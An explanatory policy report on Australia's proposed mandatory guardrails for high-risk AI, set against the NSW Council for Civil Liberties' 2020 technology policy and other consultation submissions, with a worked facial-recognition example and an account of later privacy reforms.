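# The NSW Council for Civil Liberties on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

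## What did the Australian government propose, and who was responding?

Mandatory guardrails for artificial intelligence are legal duties on organisations that build or deploy AI systems, and they are meant to apply before anyone is harmed. Australia had no such general duties in 2024. In September of that year, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources' "proposals paper", set out ten of them for AI in high-risk settings and invited public comment. One respondent was the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties (NSWCCL, or the council), a rights organisation in Australia's most populous state.

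Web searches found no copy of the council's submission, and the council's submissions page would not open, so the date, signatories, length and recommendations are unknown. The closest substitute is NSWCCL's older *Policy* on human rights and technology, which Michelle Falstein moved and Stephen Blanks seconded at the annual general meeting on 21 October 2020. Four years is a long time in this field, and the council may have changed its views or emphasis before making its submission.

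The 2020 policy covers "Digital Technology", which includes surveillance, decisions informed by AI, and other tools that collect data in bulk. In it, NSWCCL argued that Australian privacy law had fallen behind these tools while governments left the industry largely to regulate itself. It made eleven demands, including a national bill of rights, notice to people when a machine has helped to decide something about them, cheap and independent appeals, a regulator with power to audit and fine, and a moratorium on any use of a technology that the law does not yet clearly govern. NSWCCL was worried about decisions that affect individuals, such as who gets a home loan, who gets a job, and who goes to jail. The policy does not address general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which by 2024 were one of the two categories in the government's definition of high-risk AI.

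### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The department had opened its first consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper also titled *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), the response from the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, described that consultation as broad. The department wanted views on almost any way to reduce AI's risks, from regulation and technical standards to ordinary business practice.

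The government's interim response, published in January 2024, reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. Until then Australia had relied on its voluntary AI Ethics Principles from 2019. The government wanted binding rules only for high-risk settings. It planned to leave alone most AI, such as software that plans parcel deliveries or monitors the weather, which it considered low-risk. A temporary expert group, with members from law, ethics and technology and expertise in First Nations values, then advised the department on what the rules might be.

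Australian companies that use AI are already subject to privacy, consumer, copyright and anti-discrimination law, and in some industries to many other rules. The proposals paper gives several reasons for adding to them. Many statutes assume that a human acted or made the decision. People harmed by an AI system may be unable to show how it happened, because the system's workings are opaque, and the available remedies may be indirect or hard to use. Many existing laws also bind the business that uses a model but not the company that trained it, and most apply after the harm has occurred. The department wanted rules that apply earlier, and pointed to the regulation of therapeutic goods, which imposes safety obligations before a product reaches the market.

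Consultation on the new paper ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 and included sixteen questions. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, a note for the law firm MinterEllison, counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it received over 300 submissions, and most respondents agreed to publication.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

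The proposed duties would apply to two categories of AI. The first covers systems whose uses are known or foreseeable, and here the risk depends on the use: the same software might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The department proposed six principles for telling the difference. An organisation would have to consider:

- (a) the risk of adverse impacts, "without justification", on an individual's rights under Australian human rights law and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
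- (b) the risk of adverse impacts on an individual's "physical or mental health or safety";
- (c) the risk to an individual of "adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects";
- (d) the risk of adverse impacts on groups of people, or on the "collective rights of cultural groups";
- (e) the risk of adverse impacts on Australia as a whole, meaning its "economy, society, environment and rule of law";
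- (f) how severe and how extensive the impacts in (a) to (e) would be.

Organisations would apply these principles themselves and weigh them together, with no score or fixed threshold. In practice, (f) largely determines which systems count as high-risk, since almost any system poses some risk under one of the other five. Under (f), organisations would consider who would suffer the harm, how many people, how badly and how probably, and whether anything has been done to reduce the risk. The words "without justification" in (a) introduce the idea of proportionality, under which an interference with a right may be acceptable if it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does more good to the public than harm to the person.

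In the paper's employment examples, software that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be. The department also asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time, would give more certainty than principles, and whether some uses were bad enough to ban. It proposed treating defence and national security separately.

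The second category is general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. Nobody can list the uses in advance, and by the time a particular danger becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models.

The proposals paper says the second category covers only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its definition includes no test of capability. A small model that a hobbyist could adapt to several tasks would seem to qualify. The department evidently saw that the boundary might need to change, because it asked whether to define high-risk GPAI by the principles, by the advice of a scientific panel, or by technical capability, with $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ "FLOPS" (here, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as possible thresholds. The EU's Act sets minimum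 duties for every GPAI model and further ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

### The ten guardrails

Both developers and deployers would carry the duties. A developer, in the draft definitions, is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer is anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. Organisations in either role would have to:

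1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, internal capability and legal compliance;
2. run a risk management process that identifies and reduces risks;
3. protect their AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and keep monitoring them once in use;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible, through control or intervention;
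6. tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or its outcomes;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. undertake conformity assessments, which demonstrate and certify compliance.

The fifth, sixth and seventh guardrails matter most to someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a job, and the department designed them to work together. The person would learn that AI had made or informed the decision. The company would need an internal complaints process, with someone responsible for human intervention, and would have to provide enough information for the person to challenge the decision effectively. The department thought it impractical for some systems to have a person watching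 every decision as it happens, so a human would have to be able to review and reverse their output afterwards.

Other guardrails cover work the public doesn't see. The third would require that training data be lawfully obtained and its sources disclosed. The fourth would require the developer of a facial recognition system to test its accuracy on different social groups, and developers of GPAI models to test them for dangerous capabilities. The ninth includes a duty to tell the government about the training of large, state-of-the-art models with potentially dangerous capabilities.

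The tenth guardrail sounds the strictest. An organisation would need to have a high-risk system assessed before it went on the market, periodically afterwards, and again after any change that significantly affected compliance. But the department left open whether the assessor would be a government body, an independent third party or the developer itself. How strict the guardrail would be depends on that choice, because certification by a regulator is a very different safeguard from certification by the company that wants to sell the product.

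The proposal would divide duties between developers and deployers according to who can address a given risk. A bank that rents access to a model over the internet cannot inspect or correct the training data, so that job falls to the developer. The bank knows what it is using the model for, so it must assess the risks of that use. Dividing the duties is harder when a developer releases a model publicly and others modify it. Because the draft definition of a developer includes those who "adapt" models, a deployer who made changes could take on a developer's obligations. The department asked how much a deployer should be allowed to adapt a model before that happened.

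Companies could begin before any legislation passed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten guardrails, and the first nine closely follow the mandatory proposals. The tenth calls for stakeholder engagement instead of conformity assessment. A firm that adopted the standard would therefore be doing most of what the government proposed, but would not have to demonstrate its compliance.

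### Three ways to make them law

The duties would need a legal vehicle, and the department offered three.

- **Option 1, the domain-specific approach:** the government would write the guardrails into existing regulatory regimes, sector by sector, wherever they were missing.
- **Option 2, the framework approach:** Parliament would pass one law with common definitions and guardrails, which would take effect as amendments to existing laws adopted them and which existing regulators would enforce.
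- **Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach:** Parliament would pass an AI Act with enforceable duties of its own, and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it.

The proposals paper lists the benefits and limitations of each option but does not recommend one. The choice matters a good deal, especially for developers, because under the first two options the guardrails could apply only within the scope of the existing laws used to implement them.

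### No national human rights act

Principle (a) requires organisations to judge risks to human rights, but Australia has no single national law that sets out those rights. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI*, which summarises the commission's response to the consultation, states that there is "currently no human rights act in Australia". Such an act would list rights and require public bodies to respect them. Federal human rights legislation largely covers discrimination, particularly on the grounds of age, disability, race and sex.

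The department acknowledged that Australia differs from the EU, the United States and Canada, which each have an overarching charter, statute or constitution protecting rights. When the EU's AI Act refers to fundamental rights, it can rely on a charter in which Article 7 protects privacy and Article 8 protects personal data, with an independent authority to check compliance. Australia has no equivalent. The drafters therefore tied principle (a) to international as well as domestic law, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its companion on economic, social and cultural rights. Principle (c), on legal effects, partly addresses the same gap, since it is broad enough to cover rights in employment or administrative law.

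The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the inclusion of human rights in the test, and said that without a human rights act, any classification would have to refer expressly to both domestic and international law. The draft wording does so, but a company's compliance staff would still have to work out from treaties, some of them very general, what an Australian job applicant or welfare recipient is entitled to.

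In its 2020 policy, the NSW Council for Civil Liberties had already called the absence of legislated human rights protection "one of the most significant gaps" in Australia's response to data collection and AI-informed decisions. It asked for a national human rights act or charter to fill that gap.

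## Which AI did the council want treated as high-risk, and which rights did it want protected?

The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wrote its technology policy four years before the department asked for a definition of high-risk AI, and the policy has no such category. It treats all "Digital Technology" as one class, but two of its demands depend on how a technology is used. The first is that Australian legislators adopt the substance of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. That article gives people a right to avoid decisions that a machine makes alone and that have a legal or significant impact on them. The second is a moratorium on any use that the law does not clearly govern.

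Neither test would classify systems exactly as the government's six principles do. Software that recommends refusing a loan to a human loan officer does not decide alone, so it could fall outside Article 22 even if the officer almost never disagreed with it. Principle (c), on legal and similarly significant effects, would still apply. Read literally, the moratorium goes further than anything in the proposals paper, since it would halt even a harmless use if the law around it were unclear. The council probably meant something narrower, since its example was facial recognition, which it said could still show high error margins and substantial bias.

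The council worried that machine learning could perpetuate past discrimination, in what it called a "feedback loop of injustice", a phrase from Virginia Eubanks's 2017 book *Automating Inequality*. For example, if a bank's managers once refused loans to one ethnic group more often than the applicants' finances justified, software trained on those files learns to treat such applicants as poor prospects and refuses them too. Its refusals may then become training data for the next version. The policy names race, age and gender among the characteristics that could be grounds for such discrimination. The council observed that public debate had concentrated on privacy and non-discrimination, and it added the rights to equality, work, justice and health.

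The council wanted Australia to protect these rights with a national bill of rights and to implement international treaties more effectively. It did not specify how a bill should word the rights or when a government could limit them. Those details matter when a company or police force has to decide whether its own system is high-risk.

### Whose list of rights?

In its 2024 submission to the department, the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney proposed defining "risk" and "harm" by Australia's obligations under international human rights law, using the list of rights in section 3(1) of the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011. Because that list was already in legislation, the definitions would not have to wait for a human rights act. HTI also asked for clarification that principle (a) covers much more than discrimination, including free expression,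 fair trials and access to social security.

The council also objected to the words "without justification" in principle (a), which imply that a good enough reason can excuse any interference with rights. Some rights are absolute, and HTI gave freedom from torture and slavery as examples.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's submission, *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), called for a looser classification that could expand as human rights evolve. It cited the United Nations' recent recognition of a right to a healthy environment, which a definition tied to a 2011 statute would not automatically include. HTI's version is more likely to become outdated than the commission's, but it is easier for a compliance officer to apply. It is probably the better choice for a law that imposes duties on private companies, because Parliament can amend a list, whereas a company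 cannot easily comply with rights that nobody has written down yet.

The commission also noted that none of the ten guardrails expressly requires high-risk AI to comply with human rights, even though rights help determine which systems count as high-risk. It proposed amending the second guardrail, on risk management, to require developers and deployers to consider human rights and justify any limitation of them.

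The views shared by the council, the commission and HTI may well be right, but their agreement should count for less than that of three separate inquiries, because they did not form those views independently. Sophie Farthing and Edward Santow, who wrote HTI's submission with two others, had also co-written the 2019 discussion paper from which the council took its complaint about a "drift towards self-regulation". Santow had been Australia's human rights commissioner, and he sat on the expert group that advised the department.

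### Principles, a list, or both

Lawyers and universities tended to like the department's principles. The Law Society of NSW, in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), valued their flexibility. The University of Sydney, in its *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, feared that a rigid list would go out of date and let new applications escape scrutiny. It also found that the examples listed in the proposals paper set a lower threshold for high risk than the principles did. The list included "evaluating learning outcomes", for instance, and the university expected such uses to become routine. By contrast, the think tank Per Capita, in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), wanted the government to list the high-risk settings.

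HTI made the most detailed case against relying on a list alone. If the list included healthcare, software that manages a hospital's stationery would be high-risk, although it has no bearing on any patient. But a list might miss a supermarket system that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles, without permission, to build a database of shopping habits, because retail looks like a low-stakes setting. HTI added that a list would tempt organisations to misdescribe the setting in which they meant to use a system.

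These objections are good ones against a list of sectors, but they are weaker against a list of decisions, which is closer to what the commission wanted. Its example was AI that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, which would not include stationery software. The commission argued that rejected applicants struggle to prove discrimination because they cannot see how an opaque system reached its result. Naming the use in the law would at least settle whether the guardrails apply. The commission's list would not be exhaustive, and principles would cover the uses it missed.

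HTI also accepted a limited role for lists. It proposed a risk matrix in which the setting would be one factor. The others would be the likely effects on rights, health and safety, groups and society; financial loss; public benefits; and the severity, extent and likelihood of each impact. A listed setting would only suggest high risk, whereas the commission's listed applications would be high-risk without further argument.

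HTI supplied factors for the matrix but no weights, so two careful organisations could assess the same product and disagree. To address this, HTI proposed official guidance and a right to ask an independent authority to review a self-assessment. Counting public benefits is also awkward, because a diagnostic tool that helps thousands of patients is still just as dangerous to a patient it misdiagnoses. HTI relied on the proportionality test to deal with this problem.

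Industry wanted a much higher threshold. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) pointed out that the department had never made clear whether the principles were joined by "and" or by "or". With "or", almost any significant product might qualify through its effects on "the economy" under (e), while with "and", a system could discriminate against thousands of job applicants and still not qualify because it did no harm to the environment or the rule of law. The department intended organisations to weigh the principles together, but that still leaves them without a threshold.

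The association proposed combining principles with a short, regularly reviewed list, and giving most weight to principle (b), on health and safety. A system would be high-risk only if it posed a "clear and imminent threat of harm". Businesses would find that easier to apply, but it would exclude most of what had worried the council in 2020. A biased loan model, for example, poses no imminent threat because it does harm through many separate refusals, each of which may look reasonable.

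The association's own examples don't fit the test well. It accepted that using social scoring to deny people services was high-risk, as was using emotion recognition to punish workers or students. Both are serious intrusions, but neither necessarily involves imminent harm in any ordinary sense.

### An illustration: the wrong face in the crowd

In an invented example, police point cameras at 50,000 people arriving at a stadium, and software compares each face with a watchlist. Five people on the list are in the crowd, and the software flags four of them. It also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 50 people. More than nine in ten of the roughly 54 alerts are therefore mistakes, even though the software was right about 99.9% of the people who weren't on the list. Officers act on one of the mistaken alerts and stop a man who has done nothing wrong.

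Principle (a) concerns his rights, and whether it applies depends on which law defines them. If federal statutes, which deal largely with discrimination, were the only reference point, and the software misidentified everyone at the same rate, the police could argue that (a) did not apply. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects privacy, liberty and peaceful assembly. The draft principle mentions Australia's international obligations, so it should cover this case, which is why the commission insisted on keeping that reference explicit.

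The police would then argue that the interference was justified. Under the test that HTI set out, they would need a legitimate purpose, and finding wanted people is one. They would also need evidence that the system serves that purpose, and four out of five is some evidence. Necessity is harder to show, because officers with photographs or a shorter watchlist limited to violent offenders might have done the job. It also matters how intrusive it is to scan 50,000 faces, what safeguards exist, and who bears the errors. Under the proposal, the police would be the first to answer these questions, though a civil liberties group could answer them just as honestly and reach the opposite conclusion.

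The remaining principles depend less on human rights law. The stop may frighten or injure the man, which is relevant to (b), and detention or a search is a legal effect under (c). For (d), if one ethnic group made up a tenth of the crowd and the software misidentified its members five times as often as other people, that group would account for about 25 of 70 false alerts, over a third. Under (e), the danger is to public life. People may feel unable to go about their normal business because someone is always watching, as the council's 2020 policy describes. HTI wanted (e) to mention liberal democracy explicitly, partly because of facial recognition and mass surveillance.

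Principle (f) covers the severity and extent of all these harms. Both HTI and the University of Sydney wanted it to mention likelihood as well, and the university also suggested considering whether a harm can be reversed. A wrongful arrest, for example, may affect someone for years, unlike a ten-minute delay.

The university also asked whether organisations should measure risk before or after their own precautions. The answer could determine whether a police system counts as high-risk. The police might promise that an officer will check every alert, then conclude that the remaining risk is low. But human oversight is one of the duties the guardrails would impose, and if promising it takes a system out of the high-risk class, no guardrail obliges the police to keep the promise. It would be safer to classify the system by its risk before precautions, and to consider the precautions when judging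 compliance.

The stadium system is high-risk on any sensible reading, and (c) alone might be enough to cover the man whom the police stopped. But the software also scanned nearly 50,000 other people and never flagged them, and they suffered no legal effect and probably no injury. Whether they count at all depends mostly on whether privacy is among the rights in (a), or on a generous reading of (e).

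The government later decided against a dedicated AI law, IT Brief Australia reported in *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights* (2025), so no Australian police force has had to work through this exercise under a new AI Act. Even under the 2024 proposal, a security agency might have avoided it, because the department had suggested treating defence and national security separately. HTI opposed any blanket exemption, including for law enforcement. It wanted agencies to apply to an independent body for specific exceptions, much as police apply for warrants. Australia's work safety law already lets the Chief of the Defence Force declare limited exemptions with a minister's approval, while the rest of that law still applies.

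### General-purpose models

Unlike face matching, general-purpose AI has no single known purpose. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model without first assessing it against the principles, and otherwise sympathetic respondents objected. The University of Sydney supported a dedicated AI Act but thought the blanket rule would stifle local innovation. It gave the example of a chatbot that answers questions about university policies and procedures. The university said that releasing it to students "out of the box" could be high-risk, but giving it to a few policy staff who understand its limitations would not be. The Australian Information Industry Association cited customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as other harmless uses.

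The best reply is to separate the model from the product built on it. A developer training a large model cannot know whether policy staff or students will use it, so it can assess little under the principles. But it can test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, which a university renting access cannot easily do. Guardrails on the model's developer would therefore make sense even if most chatbots built on the model were low-risk. The university asked whether the department meant to cover every system that uses such a model or only the models themselves.

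This reply works well for the largest models and poorly for small ones. It also leaves a problem for organisations that modify foreign models, because the draft definition could count them as developers. The university said such modification was already fairly common. Some measure of capability seems necessary, but respondents distrusted computing power, the obvious candidate. The industry association said the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations confuses computing power with risk and may soon be obsolete. The university preferred to consider scope of impact, unexpected behaviour and context of use, with expert panels revising the indicators over time.

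The rights organisations offered less on general-purpose models. HTI had not reached a final view, and none of the commission's eight recommendations covers them. The council's 2020 policy predates the issue. Its moratorium would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because it depends on whether the law clearly governs a technology "in a specific situation", and such a model has no specific situation until somebody puts it to use.

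### Which uses to ban

The police could still use the stadium system if it were classified as high-risk, but they would first have to test it, keep records and meet the other guardrails. Rights groups thought these requirements were not enough for some uses.

Digital Rights Watch had taken the strictest position in 2023. In its submission to the earlier consultation, Floreani called for a ban on facial recognition that searches for one face among many, or that operates in real time. The stadium system does both. The commission wanted a category of prohibited uses that included social scoring and sexual deepfakes. It also put facial recognition in this category, but asked only for a moratorium on using it in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or with a high risk to human rights, until Parliament passed a specific law. That is milder than the heading "unacceptable risk"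 suggests, since a moratorium implies that some uses may eventually be acceptable.

HTI had drafted a model law for facial recognition that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable uses. For other technologies, it proposed letting a minister declare a technology high-risk or prohibited if it restricted human rights without justification. In HTI's view, software said to read a person's emotions or sexual orientation from their face would qualify if anyone used it to make significant decisions. The University of Sydney also wanted the law to include a category of banned uses, even if it began empty, so that the government could add to it quickly. A minister could act quickly, but would belong to the same government that may want to use the technology.

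An advantage of the council's 2020 moratorium is that nobody has to predict which technology will turn out to be dangerous. Anyone who wants to use a new tool must instead show that the law already covers it. The council could point to San Francisco, which had banned facial recognition in 2019, and to British MPs, who had called for a halt to live police use. Critics could object that a pause also delays benefits, such as finding a missing child in a crowd, and that the policy doesn't say who decides when the law has become clear enough.

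A deeper problem is that Parliament could pass a clear law allowing police to scan every face at every stadium, and this would arguably meet the council's test of clarity for lifting the moratorium. Only the council's other demand, for a bill of rights, would give anyone grounds to object to such a law.

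## How did the council want the rules enforced, and under which law?

The NSW Council for Civil Liberties set out its enforcement system in a 2020 policy, before the government had offered three ways to make guardrails law, so the policy has no preference among them. It proposes a new regulator, the Digital Regulatory Body, with authority over both government and business. The previous section was wrong to say that the council objected to the words "without justification" in principle (a), because the policy predates that wording.

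NSWCCL wanted this body to have access to premises and data processing equipment, and to be able to fine an organisation or ban it from processing data. It also wanted the body to audit organisations regularly, without waiting for a complaint, and to look for bias as well as breaches of the rules. Companies often resist these audits because their algorithms are trade secrets. The council proposed employing auditors with enough expertise to recognise discrimination, and having them keep the intellectual property confidential.

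For individuals, the council relied on the view of the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that public authorities should promptly tell people about any decision that AI had made or significantly informed. This is wider than Article 22 because it includes decisions that a human makes on the software's advice. The person could then ask for human intervention "at any stage" and appeal through a system affordable for people in vulnerable positions. People would keep these protections even if they consented to give them up, since the council thought nobody should be able to sign away rights under consumer law.

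The council wanted appeals to be independent. The seventh guardrail is weaker because it relies on an internal complaints process, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected to operate alongside existing outside avenues. Even if Parliament had enacted all ten guardrails as drafted, someone unhappy with a company's answer might have had no new avenue of appeal.

The council's own design is also flawed because it gives the regulator too many jobs. The same body would write policy, enforce it, campaign for human rights and promote innovation. It could promote innovation by running "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products on a live market with lighter rules and an exemption from legal liability. But the council also wanted institutions to be liable for the consequences of automated decisions. If police tested face matching in a sandbox, someone they wrongly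 stopped might have nobody to sue. Limiting sandboxes to volunteers would probably fix this, but the council didn't propose it.

### What each option would do for the man at the stadium

In the invented stadium example, police stopped a man because software confused him with someone on a watchlist. His case is a useful test of the department's three options.

| | Who writes the duties | Who enforces them | Where he would complain |
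|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: existing laws | Each agency, for the laws it administers | Existing regulators | Whichever body oversees the police, if its law now includes the guardrails |
| Option 2: framework law | Parliament once, plus amendments to other laws | Existing regulators | The same body, using common definitions |
| Option 3: AI Act | Parliament once | An independent AI regulator | The AI regulator |

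Option 1 can be quick where a regulator already has suitable powers. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, asked the industry to revise a draft code for search engines to take account of generative AI. She registered the code in September 2023, and it came into force the following March. But its AI provisions concern the worst illegal material, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and the Act behind it would not help a man at a stadium gate. He would need an amendment to the law that governs the police there. Policing in Australia is mostly a state matter, so a review of federal statutes could miss that law.

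The option could also duplicate regulation. A company that sells the same face-matching software to a police force, a shop and a bank might face three regulators, each with a different standard for adequate testing.

Option 2 reduces that problem, because the company could test against one set of definitions. It does less to close gaps, because the man cannot use his well-defined right if nobody amends the law that covers these police. The department also acknowledged that penalties and thresholds for action vary between existing regimes. Unless the amendments made these consistent, his outcome might depend on whether he complained about privacy or discrimination.

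Option 3 would help him most with evidence. An AI regulator could demand the developer's test results and the police force's records, and might discover that the software misidentified people of his ethnicity more often than others, which he could hardly find out alone. But the Act would have to bind state police, and the regulator would have to agree with the privacy and discrimination authorities on who handles a case that concerns all of them.

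None of the options guarantees him any money, and a fine goes to the government. The department described the guardrails as preventative and said that other laws would have to hold organisations accountable after harm had occurred. It listed tort, contract, product safety and corporations law as areas where liability questions were likely to arise. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia was similarly concerned that Australia's current rules may not adequately remedy some of the harms.

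The Human Technology Institute (HTI) came closest to filling this gap. HTI considered three enforcement designs, all built on existing laws:

- **Regulator-led enforcement.** A public body would pursue breaches. The man would not have to pay for a case, but the regulator would decide whether his complaint deserved its time.
- **A new cause of action.** People could go to court themselves. He could seek compensation, if he could afford a lawyer and prove what the software had done.
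- **A "piggy-back" provision.** The guardrails would attach to laws that already have their own remedies. This is the least disruptive design, but it would help him only if one of those laws already covered what had happened to him.

The first two work better together, because a regulator can get the records and a court can award damages. The man would benefit most if he could rely on the regulator's findings when he sued.

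### The case for an AI Act

Several respondents preferred option 3. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it but warned that an AI Act would be neither a complete nor a timely solution. That warning implies that the government should fix existing laws while Parliament works on the new one.

The consumer group ACCAN, which represents users of phone and internet services, treated the Act as a minimum. Its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) recommended a "default baseline" for government and business, with rules for particular sectors where necessary. This answers a common objection to option 3, that one law cannot suit both hospitals and banks. A hospital regulator could add to the baseline, and a product outside the regulated sectors would still have to meet it. ACCAN also insisted on a well-resourced regulator.

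CHOICE's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) contains the toughest enforcement package. CHOICE, a consumer advocacy organisation, wanted an AI Commissioner who could seek civil and criminal penalties, and a separate digital ombudsman to handle complaints. This split is sensible because a commissioner investigating a large developer has little time for one person's rejected loan, which is the kind of complaint an ombudsman exists to handle. It would also avoid some of the conflicts in the single body that the NSW council had proposed. Among the 2024 proposals, the ombudsman is probably closest to the cheap, independent appeals that the council wanted.

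Support for option 3 extended beyond rights and consumer groups. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommended it, along with public investment in Australia's own AI capabilities.

Others who wanted binding rules doubted that a new Act should come first. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, preferred framework legislation in the near term. Their position is reasonable if an AI Act would take years, since existing regulators could start work in the meantime. The department had conceded that an independent regulator would "take resources and time", according to the Guardian news report *Labor Considers an Artificial Intelligence Act to Impose 'Mandatory Guardrails'*. But framework legislation also requires many amendments, and each one gives an affected industry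 another chance to argue for an exception, so it would not obviously be faster.

### A licence for every system

The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties had gone much further than any of this in 2023. In its *Response to Safe and Responsible AI In Australia Discussion Paper*, vice-president Angus Murray called for an Act that would prohibit developing or using AI and automated decision systems unless an assessment showed that they complied with a licence or authorisation. Human rights would be a primary consideration in granting one.

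Under the department's proposal, the police at the stadium would decide themselves whether their system was high-risk. Under a licensing law, they could not switch it on until somebody else had agreed, so the argument about necessity and proportionality would come before anyone scanned 50,000 faces, and the man might never have been stopped. The NSW council's 2020 moratorium is similar, but it would apply only where the law was unclear, while the Queensland council would require permission either way.

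Read literally, the Queensland proposal would require a licence for software that fills in payroll forms, and a regulator with thousands of such applications would have less time to assess face-matching systems. Licensing only high-risk systems would be more practical. The tenth guardrail could have become something like this narrower licence if the government had required an independent body to assess conformity and refuse certification to systems that failed.

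### The case against

The Sydney Morning Herald's *Time-Consuming and Costly* (2024), a report on the submissions, found overwhelming support for some regulation of high-risk AI but disagreement over whether to pass a standalone European-style Act. Human rights organisations were among its supporters, while technology industry bodies mostly argued for using existing laws.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) argued against the proposal. The center, a think tank that favours light regulation, wanted the government to set goals for each sector before choosing guardrails. It also wanted rules to address risks backed by evidence, and it opposed rules that would apply only to AI.

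The last point is strong. If a police officer with a photograph, and no software, had mistaken the man for a suspect, the man would have suffered the same indignity, and it is hard to explain why he should have better remedies when software makes the mistake. One reply is that no officer can compare 50,000 faces with a watchlist in an afternoon, so software creates more errors than ever arose under the old rules. But this may be a better argument for a law about mass identification, by whatever means, than for a law about AI.

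The demand for evidence is less convincing. People often don't know that software contributed to a decision, and organisations have little reason to publish their failures. The guardrails on testing and record keeping would produce much of the evidence that the center wanted to see first.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, broadly supported the ten guardrails but argued against a new AI-specific regulator in its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It emphasised its own role in regulating new technology and pointed out that the guardrails overlap with the Privacy Act on transparency, data quality and security.

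A regulator has an interest in arguing against a rival, but the overlap is real. It is worse for the NSW council's 2020 design than for option 3, because the council's Digital Regulatory Body would have supervised compliance with data protection rules, which is largely what the OAIC already does. The department's version of option 3 allowed for expanding an existing regulator, which would avoid some of the duplication. However, the OAIC would be an awkward fit for harms that have little to do with personal information, such as those from a faulty medical device.

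The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, was the most influential sceptic. It responded to the 2024 consultation with *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). In August 2025, in the interim report of its inquiry into data and digital technology, it recommended that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law had identified the gaps. It regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort, for harms that existing or technology-neutral rules could not handle.

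This is a sound way to avoid unnecessary law, but the department had already listed several gaps in September 2024, such as the shortage of duties on developers. The commission could answer that these gaps don't prove anyone is being harmed without a remedy, and the department's paper did not settle whether anyone is. Waiting also has drawbacks, mainly for people in the position of the man at the stadium.

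### What the government did

Parliament acted first on privacy, passing the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which became law on 10 December 2024. Digital Rights Watch had welcomed the bill, with reservations, the month before in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024).

The Act created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which began on 10 June 2025. A claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy and must show that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless. The court also weighs privacy against other public interests. The right is close to the "limited statutory cause of action" for serious breaches that the council requested in 2020, and is the clearest example of the government meeting one of the council's requests.

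There is no evidence that the council caused it. The council noted at the time that the competition regulator had recommended such a right in 2019, and it cited a 2011 article that appraised three earlier reform proposals.

The new right would probably not help the man at the stadium. The police scanned his face deliberately, but they misidentified him by mistake, and the Act exempts much of what law enforcement bodies do. His chances would be better if the stadium's owner had run the cameras.

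The Act's second relevant reform begins on 10 December 2026 and will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved.

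The council had wanted the organisation to tell the individual about the decision. Under the new rule, a rejected borrower will instead have to find the bank's privacy policy and work out whether the description fits. State police forces fall outside the federal Privacy Act, so the rule would not give the man at the stadium even a description.

The 2024 Act also partly met the council's request for a powerful regulator. It gave the OAIC a wider range of penalties and stronger investigative powers, including the power to enter and search premises. Parliament did not create a Digital Regulatory Body or require the regular audits the council wanted.

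The guardrails stalled. They were still only a proposal in March 2025, when Digital Rights Watch published *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI*, which already described the international push for safe and responsible AI in the past tense. In August 2025, the AI auditing firm BABL AI reported in *Australian Government Wants Responses on Proposals for Mandatory AI Guardrails* that business groups had joined the Productivity Commission in warning against a European approach. The firm still expected framework legislation, probably in 2026.

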